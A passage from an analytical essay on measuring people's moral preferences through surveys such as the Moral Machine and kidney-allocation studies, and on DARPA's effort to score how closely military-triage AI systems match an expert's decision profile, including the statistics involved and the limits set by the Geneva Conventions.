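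The weights can also be used to predict her choices for pairs she has never seen. If A would gain two more decades but B has two more children, the weighted difference is 2 × 1.0 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, so she is predicted to pick A 73 per cent of the time. If they have equally many children, the difference is 2 and she is predicted to pick A 88 per cent of the time. Real surveys vary several features at once, and a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

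These weights depend on both a person's values, which determine the ratio between them, and her consistency, which determines their overall size. Someone with weights of 2.0 and 1.0 has the same exchange rate as our respondent, but would pick A 88 per cent of the time rather than 73 per cent. Someone who always picks the patient with more years to gain has no finite weight for years, because a larger weight always fits her answers slightly better.

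In this basic form, the model also assumes that each extra child matters as much as the last, that the weight on children stays the same regardless of the patient's other characteristics, and that the respondent prefers one option in every pair. The best-known surveys relied on these assumptions.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Awad and colleagues built it to study how people around the world make such choices, and reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) describes a typical session, which has 13 scenarios and draws on twenty kinds of character who differ in sex, age, social status, fitness and species. In one scenario, visitors must choose whether the car hits pedestrians crossing on a green light, including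 a female doctor and a cat, or sacrifices its passengers, including a girl and two elderly people.

By the time of publication the site had collected nearly 40 million data points, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022). The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

Some of the same researchers then used the answers to automate decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people to estimate a separate set of weights for each person, with a model similar to the logistic model but based on the normal curve. The researchers then averaged the weights so that a car could apply them within a split second. They also proved that, under their model, the option with the highest average score wins or ties under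 any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most common voting rules meet these conditions, so there is no need to choose between them.

The researchers tested the system by comparing its choices with the results of a simulated election among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. Averaging the weights therefore loses little compared with polling all the models, though this test did not measure how well the models match the people. Each model had 23 weights, but each person had answered only about 14 questions on average. In a separate test on invented voters with known preferences and only ten features, the method found the group's true choice 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 per cent with 100.

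Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 answers per voter may be too few, and expect much of the noise to cancel out across voters. Averaging can cancel errors that are equally likely to favour either option, but it would not correct a misreading that most voters share. It also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because their weights are larger.

Later researchers have tried to get more from the Moral Machine data. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* assumes that people resemble others in their group, and uses everyone's answers to fill the gaps in one person's. This improves predictions, but a profile based heavily on other people's answers is weaker evidence of that person's own views. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) keeps only people who gave between 100 and 500 responses. At 13 scenarios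 a session, a visitor needs eight sessions to qualify, so the remaining sample consists of enthusiasts.

Better estimates would not satisfy critics who object to using the answers. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* argues that if engineers grade a car by how closely its choices match the survey, they treat the survey as a proxy for moral facts. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that leaving race and ethnicity out of the scenarios was itself an ethical choice. That choice is easy to defend, but only by a standard that did not come from the respondents. If the designers may overrule the public about race, they need a reason to defer to it about age or social status.

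### Kidneys and food donations

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, gave the public's answers a much smaller role. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and sometimes several sets tie. The researchers used weights based on the survey answers only to break these ties.

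The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy ought to consider. Age was mentioned most often, 80 times, though the survey had given it as an example. The researchers then described eight kinds of patient, using two levels each of age, drinking habits and general health. Another 289 people compared all 28 possible pairs. A healthy 30-year-old who had rarely drunk won 94.0 per cent of the time. A 70-year-old who had drunk heavily and had skin cancer in remission won 6.4 per cent of the time.

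The researchers used these answers to give each kind of patient a score p, such that the probability of i being chosen over j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). This is equivalent to the logistic model, with each score equal to exp of the patient's weighted total. The healthy young patient scored highest, at 1, and a young patient with skin cancer in remission came second, at 0.236. The model therefore predicts that the healthy patient would be chosen over the second patient 1 / 1.236, or 81 per cent, of the time.

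Freedman and colleagues and Noothigattu and colleagues both point out that how often people choose to save the healthy patient does not show that doing so matters four times as much. Nearly everyone would choose $101 over $100, so a preference can be common even when the difference between the options is small.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of exchanges. When the survey scores were used to break ties, the most favoured patients received a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured, although the total share of matched pairs stayed at about 62 per cent. Almost all of the effect was on patients with hard-to-match blood types. The researchers then replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), and the results barely changed, so a ranking was enough for breaking ties. A ranking is not enough for an alignment score, which depends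 on the distances between numbers. Freedman and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and did not want real exchanges, where committees usually set the weights, to adopt the results.

WeBuildAI, which Lee and colleagues described in 2019, surveyed people who would be affected by its decisions. It helped 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, decide which of hundreds of organisations should receive each food donation. Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, report that the participants were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and staff. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

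Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand, then choose whether it or the fitted model represented them better. The chosen models voted on where each donation should go. A food-bank volunteer who looks at her weights and rejects them has taken a first step towards reflective equilibrium. The Moral Machine's visitors could not do this, because they never saw the weights that the voting system assigned to them.

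### When people would rather not choose

Bigman and Gray (2020), in "Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles", objected that the Moral Machine forced people to discriminate. When they added the option of treating everyone equally, many people chose it. The Moral Machine team defended its method in a published reply, arguing that choices in concrete scenarios can reveal trade-offs people may not express when asked directly.

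The reply is partly convincing. A visitor who thinks that sex should not matter can ignore it when choosing, and over enough scenarios her weight for sex will come out close to zero. But she has no way to ask for the car to choose at random. And if she picks the woman only because she has to give an answer, she has not endorsed a policy of saving women.

A third option would not fix everything, because equal treatment is a feature of many decisions taken together. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) prove that questions about single cases can miss such priorities. In one of their examples, a rule has to settle two equally common cases, each in favour of group a or group b. A person wants the two groups to do about equally well, with a very slight lean towards a, so her ideal rule gives each group one case. When a researcher asks about either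 case alone, she doesn't know how the rule will settle the other, so she follows her slight lean and answers a. A model fitted to her answers would predict that she wants a rule that favours group a both times, which is almost the worst rule by her own standards.

Some priorities, including a strict form of egalitarianism, cannot be detected from answers about single cases, however many questions the researcher asks. Triage probes also present one scene at a time, so a medic who wants her own unit and allied soldiers to fare equally over a whole day cannot express that in a choice between two casualties.

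People may also be undecided about a single case. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should receive a kidney. The first group, of 60 people, had to choose a patient, while the second, of 62, could also answer that a coin flip should decide. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers, or 30 per cent.

Forcing a choice in a survey could be harmless if undecided people picked at random, or if they picked as everyone else did. The researchers tested and rejected both ideas. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient in each pair received 83 per cent of the votes. In the group that could choose a coin flip instead, this patient received 89 per cent of the decided votes, and would have received 77 per cent of all votes if the coin answers had been split evenly. The forced result lies between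 these two figures. If the groups were otherwise alike, undecided people who have to choose must favour the popular patient about 71 per cent of the time. This is less often than decided people do, and the recorded choices don't show the difference.

McElfresh and colleagues list several reasons for indecision. The patients may seem nearly equal, both may seem too deserving to refuse, or each may be better in some respect. Some people also do not want to "play god". Choosing to flip a coin doesn't show which reason applies, so that choice alone doesn't prove that the options are on a par in Chang's sense.

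Undecided answers can be informative. If the respondent from the earlier example cannot choose between one more decade and two more children, the researcher learns her exchange rate, whereas a firm choice would show only which side of it she is on. Flanigan and Si tested this with simulated people who weighed five features. Some had to choose even when undecided, so they flipped a coin, followed their most important feature, or favoured whoever resembled them. The estimated weights were then wrong by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions were usually good, losing at most 2.6 per cent of the benefit at stake on average, but the single worst decision lost 17 to 39 per cent.

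Allowing "undecided" as an answer usually made learning faster, except when indecision was very common. In one intermediate setting, the error in the weights, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With forced answers, it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as the model assumed. The simulated people also reported their indecision honestly, but Flanigan and Si concede that real respondents might choose "undecided" to save effort.

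### The same question on another day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and features in a different order. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another. They measured how often a person's answer to a repeated pair differed from the answer that person gave more often.

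People changed their answers less than 1 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, but between 10 and 14 per cent of the time on the four pairs that divided respondents. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study never changed an answer. These rates count departures from a person's usual choice, which makes people look steadier than comparing two of their answers would. Someone who departs from her usual choice 14 per cent of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

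The closeness of the choice best predicted whether people would change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues measured closeness by estimating the weight each person gave to each feature, then calculating the weighted difference between the two patients. The smaller the difference, the more often the person switched (a correlation of 0.43 between difference and stability on the divisive pairs). The number of features on which the patients differed explained little. Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause, since people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice. The survey also let them go back after each choice, but they did so less than 2 per cent of the time.

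The researchers then fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person agreed across all possible pairs of patients. They agreed about 80 per cent of the time, while models of different people agreed about 74 per cent of the time. These two figures are not directly comparable, because each single-session model was fitted to only 60 answers, whereas the models compared between people used all of a person's sessions. Even for an imaginary respondent who always followed one fixed rule, the session models agreed only about 88 per cent of the time. So more than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions could come from having too few answers to fit a model.

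Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. The average rate of change ranged from 6 to 20 per cent, depending on the pair, and was higher when the patients' advantages conflicted more. Close choices again predicted change, and the changed answers could not themselves have created this link, because the study estimated closeness without using the repeated questions. Using many features to decide also predicted change. The true rates may be higher, because 823 other people passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions, and people who finish a repetitive survey are probably more careful than average.

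The fitted models also drifted. A person's models tended to agree less the longer the gap between two sessions, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers split people at the median on how steady their answers were and on how steady their models were. The 147 people who were steady on both tended to rely increasingly on their most important feature as the sessions went on. The 153 who were unsteady on both kept using many features and changing how much weight they gave each one.

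A model trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the doubly unsteady group than for the doubly steady one. Its errors for the unsteady group also tended to increase the more questions had passed since training. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict random variation in a person's answers. Low agreement between a machine and a medic can therefore mean that the machine is poor or that the medic is inconsistent, and researchers need to repeat questions to tell which.

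### What people say while they choose

A retest can show that an answer changed, but not why. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public as they compared kidney patients. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing new rules.

Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise did not give every additional unit of a feature the same weight. One cared whether a patient had children but not whether there were one or two, because the suffering would be enormous in both cases. A fixed weight per child cannot represent this view, because it makes a second child count as much as the first. Others thought that time on the waiting list mattered only from about five years onward. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on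 average.

Some participants also said that the importance of one feature depended on another. Two thought that having children mattered only if the children or the patient were young, which a fixed weight cannot represent. Another reported giving more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. This is weaker evidence against fixed weights than it sounds, because when the other differences are small, waiting time will decide the choice even if its weight has not changed.

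*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) builds many of these habits into a model, using thresholds, diminishing returns and simple counts of advantages, and reports high accuracy on kidney choices from two earlier studies. This may be only a modest gain in accuracy, because the general-purpose models of Boerstler and colleagues already predicted about 90 per cent of choices. Modelling the reasoning correctly matters more in unusual cases. A machine that has learned a fixed weight for each child will strongly favour a patient with six children over a patient with one, and the participant who saw no difference between one child and two would probably object.

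Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview. One first said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, then came to see them as a sign of quality of life after a transplant. Two others reversed their views on dependants when the interviewers asked for their reasons. Six were unsure of their decisions, which some said could change with more information about the patients.

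Flanigan and Si reread the transcripts for signs of indecision, such as hedging, self-correction and arguing back and forth. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and eight interviews had signs in at least two of the three comparisons. Hedging is common in ordinary speech, so probably fewer than 18 participants were truly torn, but some plainly were. One participant chose a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision".

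### Noise, or a view still forming

If instability is only noise, asking more questions can average it out. The logistic model predicts some changed answers because it gives probabilities. For a weighted difference of about 1.8, it predicts that a person will depart from her usual choice 14 per cent of the time. A single answer from her therefore matches her usual choice 86 per cent of the time, and the majority of five independent answers matches it 98 per cent of the time.

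Close choices are much harder to settle by repeating the question. If a medic favours one patient by only 55 to 45, the majority of five answers matches her leaning just 59 per cent of the time, and reaching 95 per cent would take about 270 answers. Asking about many different pairs is more efficient, because every answer helps to estimate the same weights, but this works only if the weights stay the same and the model has the right form. A medic's profile should therefore come with a margin of error. If two machines both fall within it, the survey cannot show which of them matches her better.

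Most of the instability in these studies looks like noise of this kind. It is concentrated in close choices, as the model predicts, and a person's models change only slightly over two weeks. But some of it looks like reflection, since the interview participants who changed their minds gave reasons. People also relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been reflecting on what they cared about, but they may equally have been getting tired. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone are not enough to tell which, so any precise split between noise and reflection would be a guess.

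Researchers could learn more by showing people their conflicting answers and asking which one they stand by, and why. *From Weights to Words* (2026) takes a step in this direction with a 450-person experiment that adds written feedback to choices between everyday moral dilemmas. It tests whether the feedback helps recover people's preferences and whether they endorse the result.

A researcher should average a medic's answers if they vary around a settled view, but set aside older answers that the medic has since rejected for a reason.

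## Measuring how an individual expert decides

In one of the kidney studies, researchers asked a single person as many as 600 questions. A hospital commander preparing for a deployment is unlikely to answer that many. DARPA told its research teams to ask no more than hundreds of questions across all the scenarios in a domain. It hoped that service members could one day answer them in the field, as the last step before accepting a system. The teams ended up measuring some attributes with about a dozen answers per person, so they needed a way to build a profile from very little data.

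### A space of attributes

DARPA's 2022 call describes the framework as a space in which each attribute is an axis. In the call's example, one axis runs from tolerating risk to avoiding it, and the other runs from maximising (searching for the best option) to satisficing (taking the first option that is good enough). A person's answers to the probes determine their position in this space.

The researchers first map the positions of a reference pool, a group of perhaps three to five experts whom the military already trusts with such decisions. Each expert answers the probes alone. Their positions form a reference distribution, which shows how common each combination of attributes is in the pool. A system then answers the same probes. Its alignment score is close to 1 if its position is near those of many experts, and close to 0 if it is at the fringes of the distribution.

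DARPA rightly did not expect the experts to agree on difficult decisions, but a system still needs a single target. In Phase 1, that target was the largest cluster in the pool. If five experts split three to two, the system would follow the three, and replacing one of them could move the target to the other cluster. That is a weak basis for DARPA's long-term example, in which the pool's way of deciding becomes the standard for triage systems across the whole force. Phase 2 avoided this problem by matching a system to one person, but the result then depends on how well the researchers have measured that person.

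### From interviews to scored answers

Hu and colleagues chose which attributes to measure by drawing on earlier research and on cognitive task analysis, a type of interview that brings out how experts reach their judgements. Cohn and colleagues also gave people psychometric tests, standard questionnaires for stable traits such as risk aversion, frugality and deference to rules. They planned to link the attributes to the test results. For example, someone who defers to rules on a questionnaire should also tend to follow protocol when choosing between casualties. This is a sensible check because the questionnaire uses different wording from the probes and doesn't involve their casualties, but Cohn and colleagues don't report how strong the correlations were.

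They based their probes on a theory that divides a decision into three phases: working out what is going on, comparing plans, and committing to one. Perception of risk matters most in the first phase and values in the other two. The triage probes are designed to test the second phase, and most measure one of two attributes. "Volume of life" is the tendency to save as many people as possible. "Quality of life" is the tendency to favour casualties who will function well afterwards.

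In a typical volume-of-life probe, a combat medic has two casualties and the participant chooses one of five actions. Favouring the casualty who is more likely to survive scores high, and favouring the one in greater danger scores low. The participant never sees these scores.

Early participants often lacked the information to apply their own priorities with confidence, so Cohn and colleagues added an estimate of the severity of each casualty's injuries, calculated from the visible vital signs. This helped separate participants' values from their skill, which attributes are supposed to exclude. Without the estimate, a medic who wants to save the most lives but misjudges who can survive looks like someone who doesn't want to save the most lives. Real casualties do not come with severity scores, and the researchers describe this as a move from "immersive" scenarios to "salient" ones. The change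 gives up some of the psychological fidelity that DARPA had asked for, but clarity seems more important for measuring values.

### The first study

Cohn and colleagues first asked whether the method could detect differences between people. Ten people, a mix of medical professionals and laypeople, worked through three triage scenarios. With advice from a retired Army surgeon, the researchers had picked three attributes: willingness to deny or withdraw care, priority given to quality of life, and priority given to mission success. Experts scored the answers on each attribute, and the researchers looked for clusters.

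The researchers found clusters among the answers and concluded that distinct styles of decision-making emerge even when no answer is correct. The study gives only weak support for this. It produced "a total of 28 probe responses", which could mean 28 from each of the ten people or 28 in all, about three each. Each point in the published plot is a single answer, so the clusters show that answers fall into types, but not that one person's answers stay within one type, as a personal style would require.

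The study also mixed laypeople with professionals, so if the two groups ended up in different clusters, the cause could be medical training rather than any attribute. It was still a reasonable first step, and it showed that the procedure could run from start to finish.

### The trouble with a single number

A person's profile can be recorded as one number for each attribute, such as 0.8 for volume of life. Cohn and colleagues tested this in a small internal trial with three other attributes (maximising, orthodoxy and sacred values) and scenarios set in deserts, jungles, cities and submarines. With single numbers as targets, alignment scores mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for systems whose decisions the researchers had crafted to match the target ideally.

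The paper doesn't explain the squeeze, but an invented example shows one way it can arise. Suppose a medic picks the life-maximising option, worth 1, in 80 per cent of probes and the alternative, worth 0, in the rest. Her average, 0.8, is the target. If a researcher measures how far each of a system's answers is from 0.8, a perfect copy of the medic is off by 0.2 in 80 per cent of probes and by 0.8 in the rest. Its average error is 0.32 (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), so it scores 0.68. A cruder system that always picks the life-maximising option is always off by 0.2, so it scores 0.80 and ranks above the perfect copy.

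Comparing averages instead would give full marks to the copy, but also to a system that always chose a compromise worth 0.8, which the medic never does.

Cohn and colleagues switched to describing each person by a distribution of scores, and found that the alignment scores then covered a wider range. The old method had to be replaced because systems that deserved to pass were failing. But random errors would also spread the scores out, so the wider range alone doesn't show that the new method is right. A better test is whether systems built to match a person score high and systems built to mismatch score low. DARPA's call had suggested such a test, in which a person follows a script of decisions that displays known attributes.

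### Turning a few answers into a curve

A dozen answers make a very ragged distribution. To smooth it, Cohn and colleagues use a kernel density estimate. The method places a small bump, usually bell-shaped, over each answer's score and averages the bumps into one curve. In symbols, for n answers with scores x₁ to xₙ, the height of the curve at x is:

f(x) = (1 / nh) · Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

K is the shape of the bump and h, the bandwidth, sets its width. The curve is high where there are many answers and low where there are few. It keeps information that an average would lose. For example, a medic who consistently gives middling answers gets one hump in the centre, while a medic who alternates between extremes gets a hump at each end.

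The researcher chooses the bandwidth, and this choice can change the alignment score considerably. Suppose one person's answers all score 0.2 and another's all score 0.8. If the bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.1, the two profiles barely overlap, and a score of the kind explained below is about 0.01. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the same answers give about 0.51, so two people who never agreed would look half aligned. Fixing one bandwidth for everyone in advance would at least prevent anyone from tuning it to get the result they want.

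Smoothing also cannot replace missing answers. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario, and they chose kernel density estimates so that they could use fewer. Their first structured experiment, a dry run, used about 12 probes per attribute, which they later judged too few for a detailed curve.

If a medic picks the life-maximising option 80 per cent of the time and her answers are independent, an estimate of that rate from 12 answers has a margin of error of roughly 23 percentage points either way. The margin falls to about 14 points with 30 answers and about 11 with 50.

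In their third study, the researchers cut the number of probes per scenario to six, arguing that the severity estimates made the choices clearer. The estimates may well reduce the noise in each answer, but a person with no preference would still have an 11 per cent chance of picking the life-maximising option at least five times out of six.

### Comparing two curves

To compare a person's profile with a system's, Cohn and colleagues use Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It compares each distribution with the average of the two. If P is the person's distribution, Q is the system's, and M = ½(P + Q), then:

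JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ P(i) · log₂(P(i) / M(i))

The sum runs over all possible answers i. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

If the medic picks the life-maximising option 80 per cent of the time and a system picks it 50 per cent of the time, then P is (0.8, 0.2), Q is (0.5, 0.5) and M is (0.65, 0.35).

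- D(P‖M) = 0.8 · log₂(0.8 / 0.65) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2 / 0.35) ≈ 0.078
- D(Q‖M) = 0.5 · log₂(0.5 / 0.65) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5 / 0.35) ≈ 0.068
- JSD = ½ (0.078 + 0.068) ≈ 0.073 bits

The simplest way to turn a divergence into an alignment score is to subtract it from 1. Here that gives 0.93, which looks like an excellent match even though the system chooses randomly between the two options with equal probability.

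The table adds three other systems. Its last column shows how often each system would make the same choice as the medic if neither one's choices depended on the details of the case.

| How often the system picks the life-maximising option | Divergence (bits) | 1 minus divergence | Same choice as the medic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 1.00 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.073 | 0.93 | 50% |
| 100% | 0.108 | 0.89 | 80% |
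| 20% | 0.278 | 0.72 | 32% |

A system with the opposite preference, which picks the life-maximising option only 20 per cent of the time, still scores 0.72. Taking the square root of the divergence before subtracting, as some researchers do, would spread the scores out, giving the coin 0.73 and the reversed system 0.47. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a coin toss would score on the same probes.

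The order of the systems is a more serious problem than the size of the numbers. The coin scores higher than the system that always saves the most lives, although that system agrees with the medic far more often, because the score rewards a system for being as variable as the person. Whether it should depends on why she varies. If her exceptions are mistakes, a system that copies their frequency only adds mistakes of its own. If she has reasons for them, the system needs to make its exceptions in the same cases, and a distribution of scores doesn't record which cases those were. Suppose she and a system each pick the life-maximising option in eight probes out of ten, but make their two exceptions on different probes. Their distributions are identical and the alignment score is 1, but they disagree on four probes out of ten.

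DARPA's call had already defined an aligned system as one that exhibits the same attributes as the trusted humans "in the same contexts". A score that compared answers probe by probe would come closer to that definition, but it would need more answers to each probe.

### Who decides what an answer reveals

All of this arithmetic depends on the scores assigned to the options. Difficult decisions have no answer key, but the method in effect uses one for the scores. Someone has to rate "treat the woman" as high on volume of life, and experts can disagree about that rating as well as about whether to treat her.

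Cohn and colleagues' definitions show how easily a score can include a value judgement. They describe high scorers as favouring "collective benefits and strategic resource use", and low scorers as responding to immediate or emotional considerations. A medic who always treats the casualty in the gravest danger, because she believes on principle that the worst off come first, would get a low score and be wrongly described as responding to immediate or emotional considerations. A machine built to match that description might then treat her principle as a lapse to be imitated under stress.

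A single choice can also fit more than one attribute, as it did with risk aversion and fairness in the probe about the six soldiers. Similarly, the casualty who is more likely to survive is often also more likely to recover well, so choosing that casualty can fit both volume of life and quality of life. Writers can separate the two by varying one while holding the other constant, but this requires extra probes, and the profile already has too few.

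Cohn and colleagues also concluded that fixed expert scores can introduce bias and miss the diversity of human reasoning. They later rescored their third study against the answers of a larger population. That removes the dependence on a few experts' opinions of each option, but it does not reveal why anyone chose it. Researchers could find out by asking people to explain a sample of their triage choices, as the kidney interviewers did.

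### Whether the attributes stay put

A profile taken at a desk is useful only if it still describes the person in a tent full of casualties. Cohn and colleagues call this invariance, and it is one of their founding principles. In their example, a medic who wants to save the most lives first treats the casualties with the best odds, then turns to the critical ones once she has saved enough people. They argue that the attribute behind her behaviour stays the same even though the behaviour changes.

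That account of the medic is plausible, but it makes the principle hard to test, because both consistent and changing choices would count as signs of a stable attribute. To test it, a researcher would have to predict the change beforehand, for instance that she will switch once four of six casualties are safe, and then see whether she does. DARPA was more cautious in its 2022 call, warning that attributes may change across scenarios.

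Three years later, DARPA still considered this an open question. Its August 2025 call for small-business research, *SBIR*, asks researchers to validate "the scientific hypothesis" that people's decisions can be linked to their attributes, and that these attributes "are identifiable and measurable". It also asks for models that allow for varying consistency in a person's decisions. DARPA had no standard list of attributes to offer applicants, and told them it needed "to understand what to align to".

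The programme's own choices fit that admission. Of the three attributes in the first study, only quality of life reappeared in Cohn and colleagues' later experiments. The evaluation team then measured four others, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define as follows:

- merit focus, or giving priority according to a patient's moral responsibility for the situation
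- affiliation focus, or giving priority according to how closely a patient is associated with one's own unit
- personal safety, or putting one's own safety first when triage is dangerous
- search or stay, or looking for more casualties in place of treating the ones already found

Changing the list is normal in young research, but it means we can infer little about the other attributes from evidence for one. A machine could also match a commander on every measured attribute and still differ from her on one that nobody thought to measure.

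The best evidence that the attributes reflect more than how people answer questions comes from virtual reality. McVay and colleagues used people's answers to the attribute probes to predict what they would do in a virtual scene where they were not limited to a short list of options. They report that the answers predicted the order in which people treated casualties, whom they evacuated, how they tagged casualties for priority, how they positioned themselves, and how they reacted when a threat appeared.

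This result is important if it holds up, because someone who favours her own unit on a questionnaire and then walks past a stranger to reach a comrade has shown the same tendency in two quite different ways. But the presentation lists the kinds of effect without their sizes, so we can't tell whether an attribute score predicts most of what a medic does or only makes some choices slightly more likely. It also doesn't give the number of comparisons the team made. Four attributes and five kinds of behaviour allow 20 pairings, and at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about one of them would pass by chance even if no real effects existed.

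The order of the tasks could also affect the results. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with the same methods at two military sites in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, medics answered desktop scenarios and then entered virtual reality. Someone who has just declared a preference may act on it partly to be consistent. Testing people again some months later would address this and show whether profiles last. Cohn and colleagues list change over time as a topic for future research. There is some reason for concern, because some answers to divisive questions in the kidney studies shifted within two weeks.

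### Measuring what the law forbids

Even if a commander's profile accurately shows that she favours her own soldiers, international law restricts how a machine may use that information. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention (*Geneva Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded*, 1949) requires each side to care for the wounded in its power without adverse distinction on grounds such as nationality or political opinion. It also allows only urgent medical reasons to set the order of treatment.

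Lawyers and armed forces interpret this literally. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) states that medical reasons, "and not nationality", authorise priority. *Wounded and sick persons*, an entry in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, states that protection of the wounded is now also part of customary law, under which only medical grounds can justify a distinction. The U.S. Air Force's health doctrine lists making treatment decisions on any basis other than "medical priority, urgency, or severity of wounds" as an example of a violation of the Conventions. A medical unit could lose its protected status as one of the possible consequences listed there.

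Volume of life is the easiest attribute to defend under this rule, because a medic at either end of the scale gives a medical reason, either the chance of survival or the danger of death. Quality of life is doubtful because, although a patient's likely recovery is a medical matter, Cohn and colleagues count being "able to return to duty" as an example of good recovery, and the army's need to have a soldier back is a military reason. Priority for the mission, from the first study, is a military reason by definition, and merit focus and affiliation focus are not medical either.

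The clash is clearest where the injuries differ. In the *ALIGN* demonstration, the system set to high moral desert passed over the thief even though his wounds were worse. Geneva law doesn't cover an ordinary robbery, because the Convention applies to armed conflict. But if the thief were a captured enemy fighter and the other man a soldier he had shot, the same output would break the rule. That case wouldn't be a difficult decision in the sense that matters here, because the law determines the answer even if medics might disagree about it.

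The preference is more arguable when injuries are comparable. Dstl describes affiliation focus as a preference for someone from a similar military background "with all injuries being comparable". Medical need then doesn't determine who should be treated first, and a medic has to start with somebody. One could argue that a preference which only breaks ties deprives nobody of care they would have received based on need. On a strict reading of the rule that only medical reasons can authorise priority, though, unit membership cannot break the tie, and the medic should take whoever is nearest or choose at random. If own-unit soldiers win every tie, prisoners will also wait longer over a long day, and nationality will in effect have decided the order of treatment.

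The programme can reply that measuring a tendency doesn't endorse it, and that if medics do favour their own side, the armed forces are better off knowing. A profile could also help a hospital decide whom to leave out of a reference pool. Engineers who can raise an attribute can also lower it, so they could set a system's affiliation focus to zero, whatever its commander's is.

DARPA also made law and ethics one of the programme's four strands of work. The team responsible was to advise the researchers on military policy and rules of engagement, and to lead a review of the legal, moral and ethical implications of each design choice during development. It was also to draft a certification model setting out the standards a triage system must meet before anyone approves its use, and how to test for them. DARPA gave this work to the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence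 and Security and the Institute for Defense Analyses, with outside experts on ethical, legal and social questions. The programme manager, Matt Turek, expected that people would be able to override the resulting systems, but that helps only if someone is watching, and the programme was mainly interested in systems that decide unsupervised.

Cohn and colleagues warn that personalised systems could amplify individual biases, for example by giving lower priority to patients with severe disabilities. They want such systems to complement official doctrine and never override it.

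The alignment score, however, penalises a system for following the law when the expert does not. Suppose a commander has to choose repeatedly between one of her own soldiers and a more badly wounded prisoner, and treats her own soldier first 80 per cent of the time. A system that follows medical need would always treat the prisoner first. The divergence between them is 0.61 bits, so the lawful system scores 0.39, while a system that copies the commander's violations scores 1. Legal advice during development does not change this, because the penalty is part of the formula.

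One remedy is to apply the law first and compute the score only over the options it allows. This leaves plenty to measure for volume of life. For merit focus and affiliation focus, only ties remain, and nothing remains on the strict reading.

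## Tests of whether language models can match a target profile

After measuring a commander's profile, researchers need a machine whose decisions match it. A few dozen probes provide far too few examples to retrain a language model for each commander, so most systems in this field leave the model unchanged and describe the target profile to it in words each time it makes a decision.

### Setting a model by description

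Hu and colleagues wrote instructions for a high and a low level of each of their six attributes. The instructions for high moral desert tell the model to favour patients "who have demonstrated moral merit", such as people injured while helping others. Those for low moral desert tell it to decide by medical urgency or other factors unrelated to conduct. The scenario and its numbered options follow the instructions, and the model must write out its reasoning before giving the number of its choice.

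Instructions like these reversed the system's choice in the *ALIGN* demonstration. Without a target, the system treated the thief first, but with a target of high moral desert, it first treated the person who had tried to stop him. The scenario and the model, a small open model called Mistral 7B, were the same both times, so the instructions alone made the difference. A target of low moral desert would presumably have led to the same choice as no target, since going by urgency also puts the thief first.

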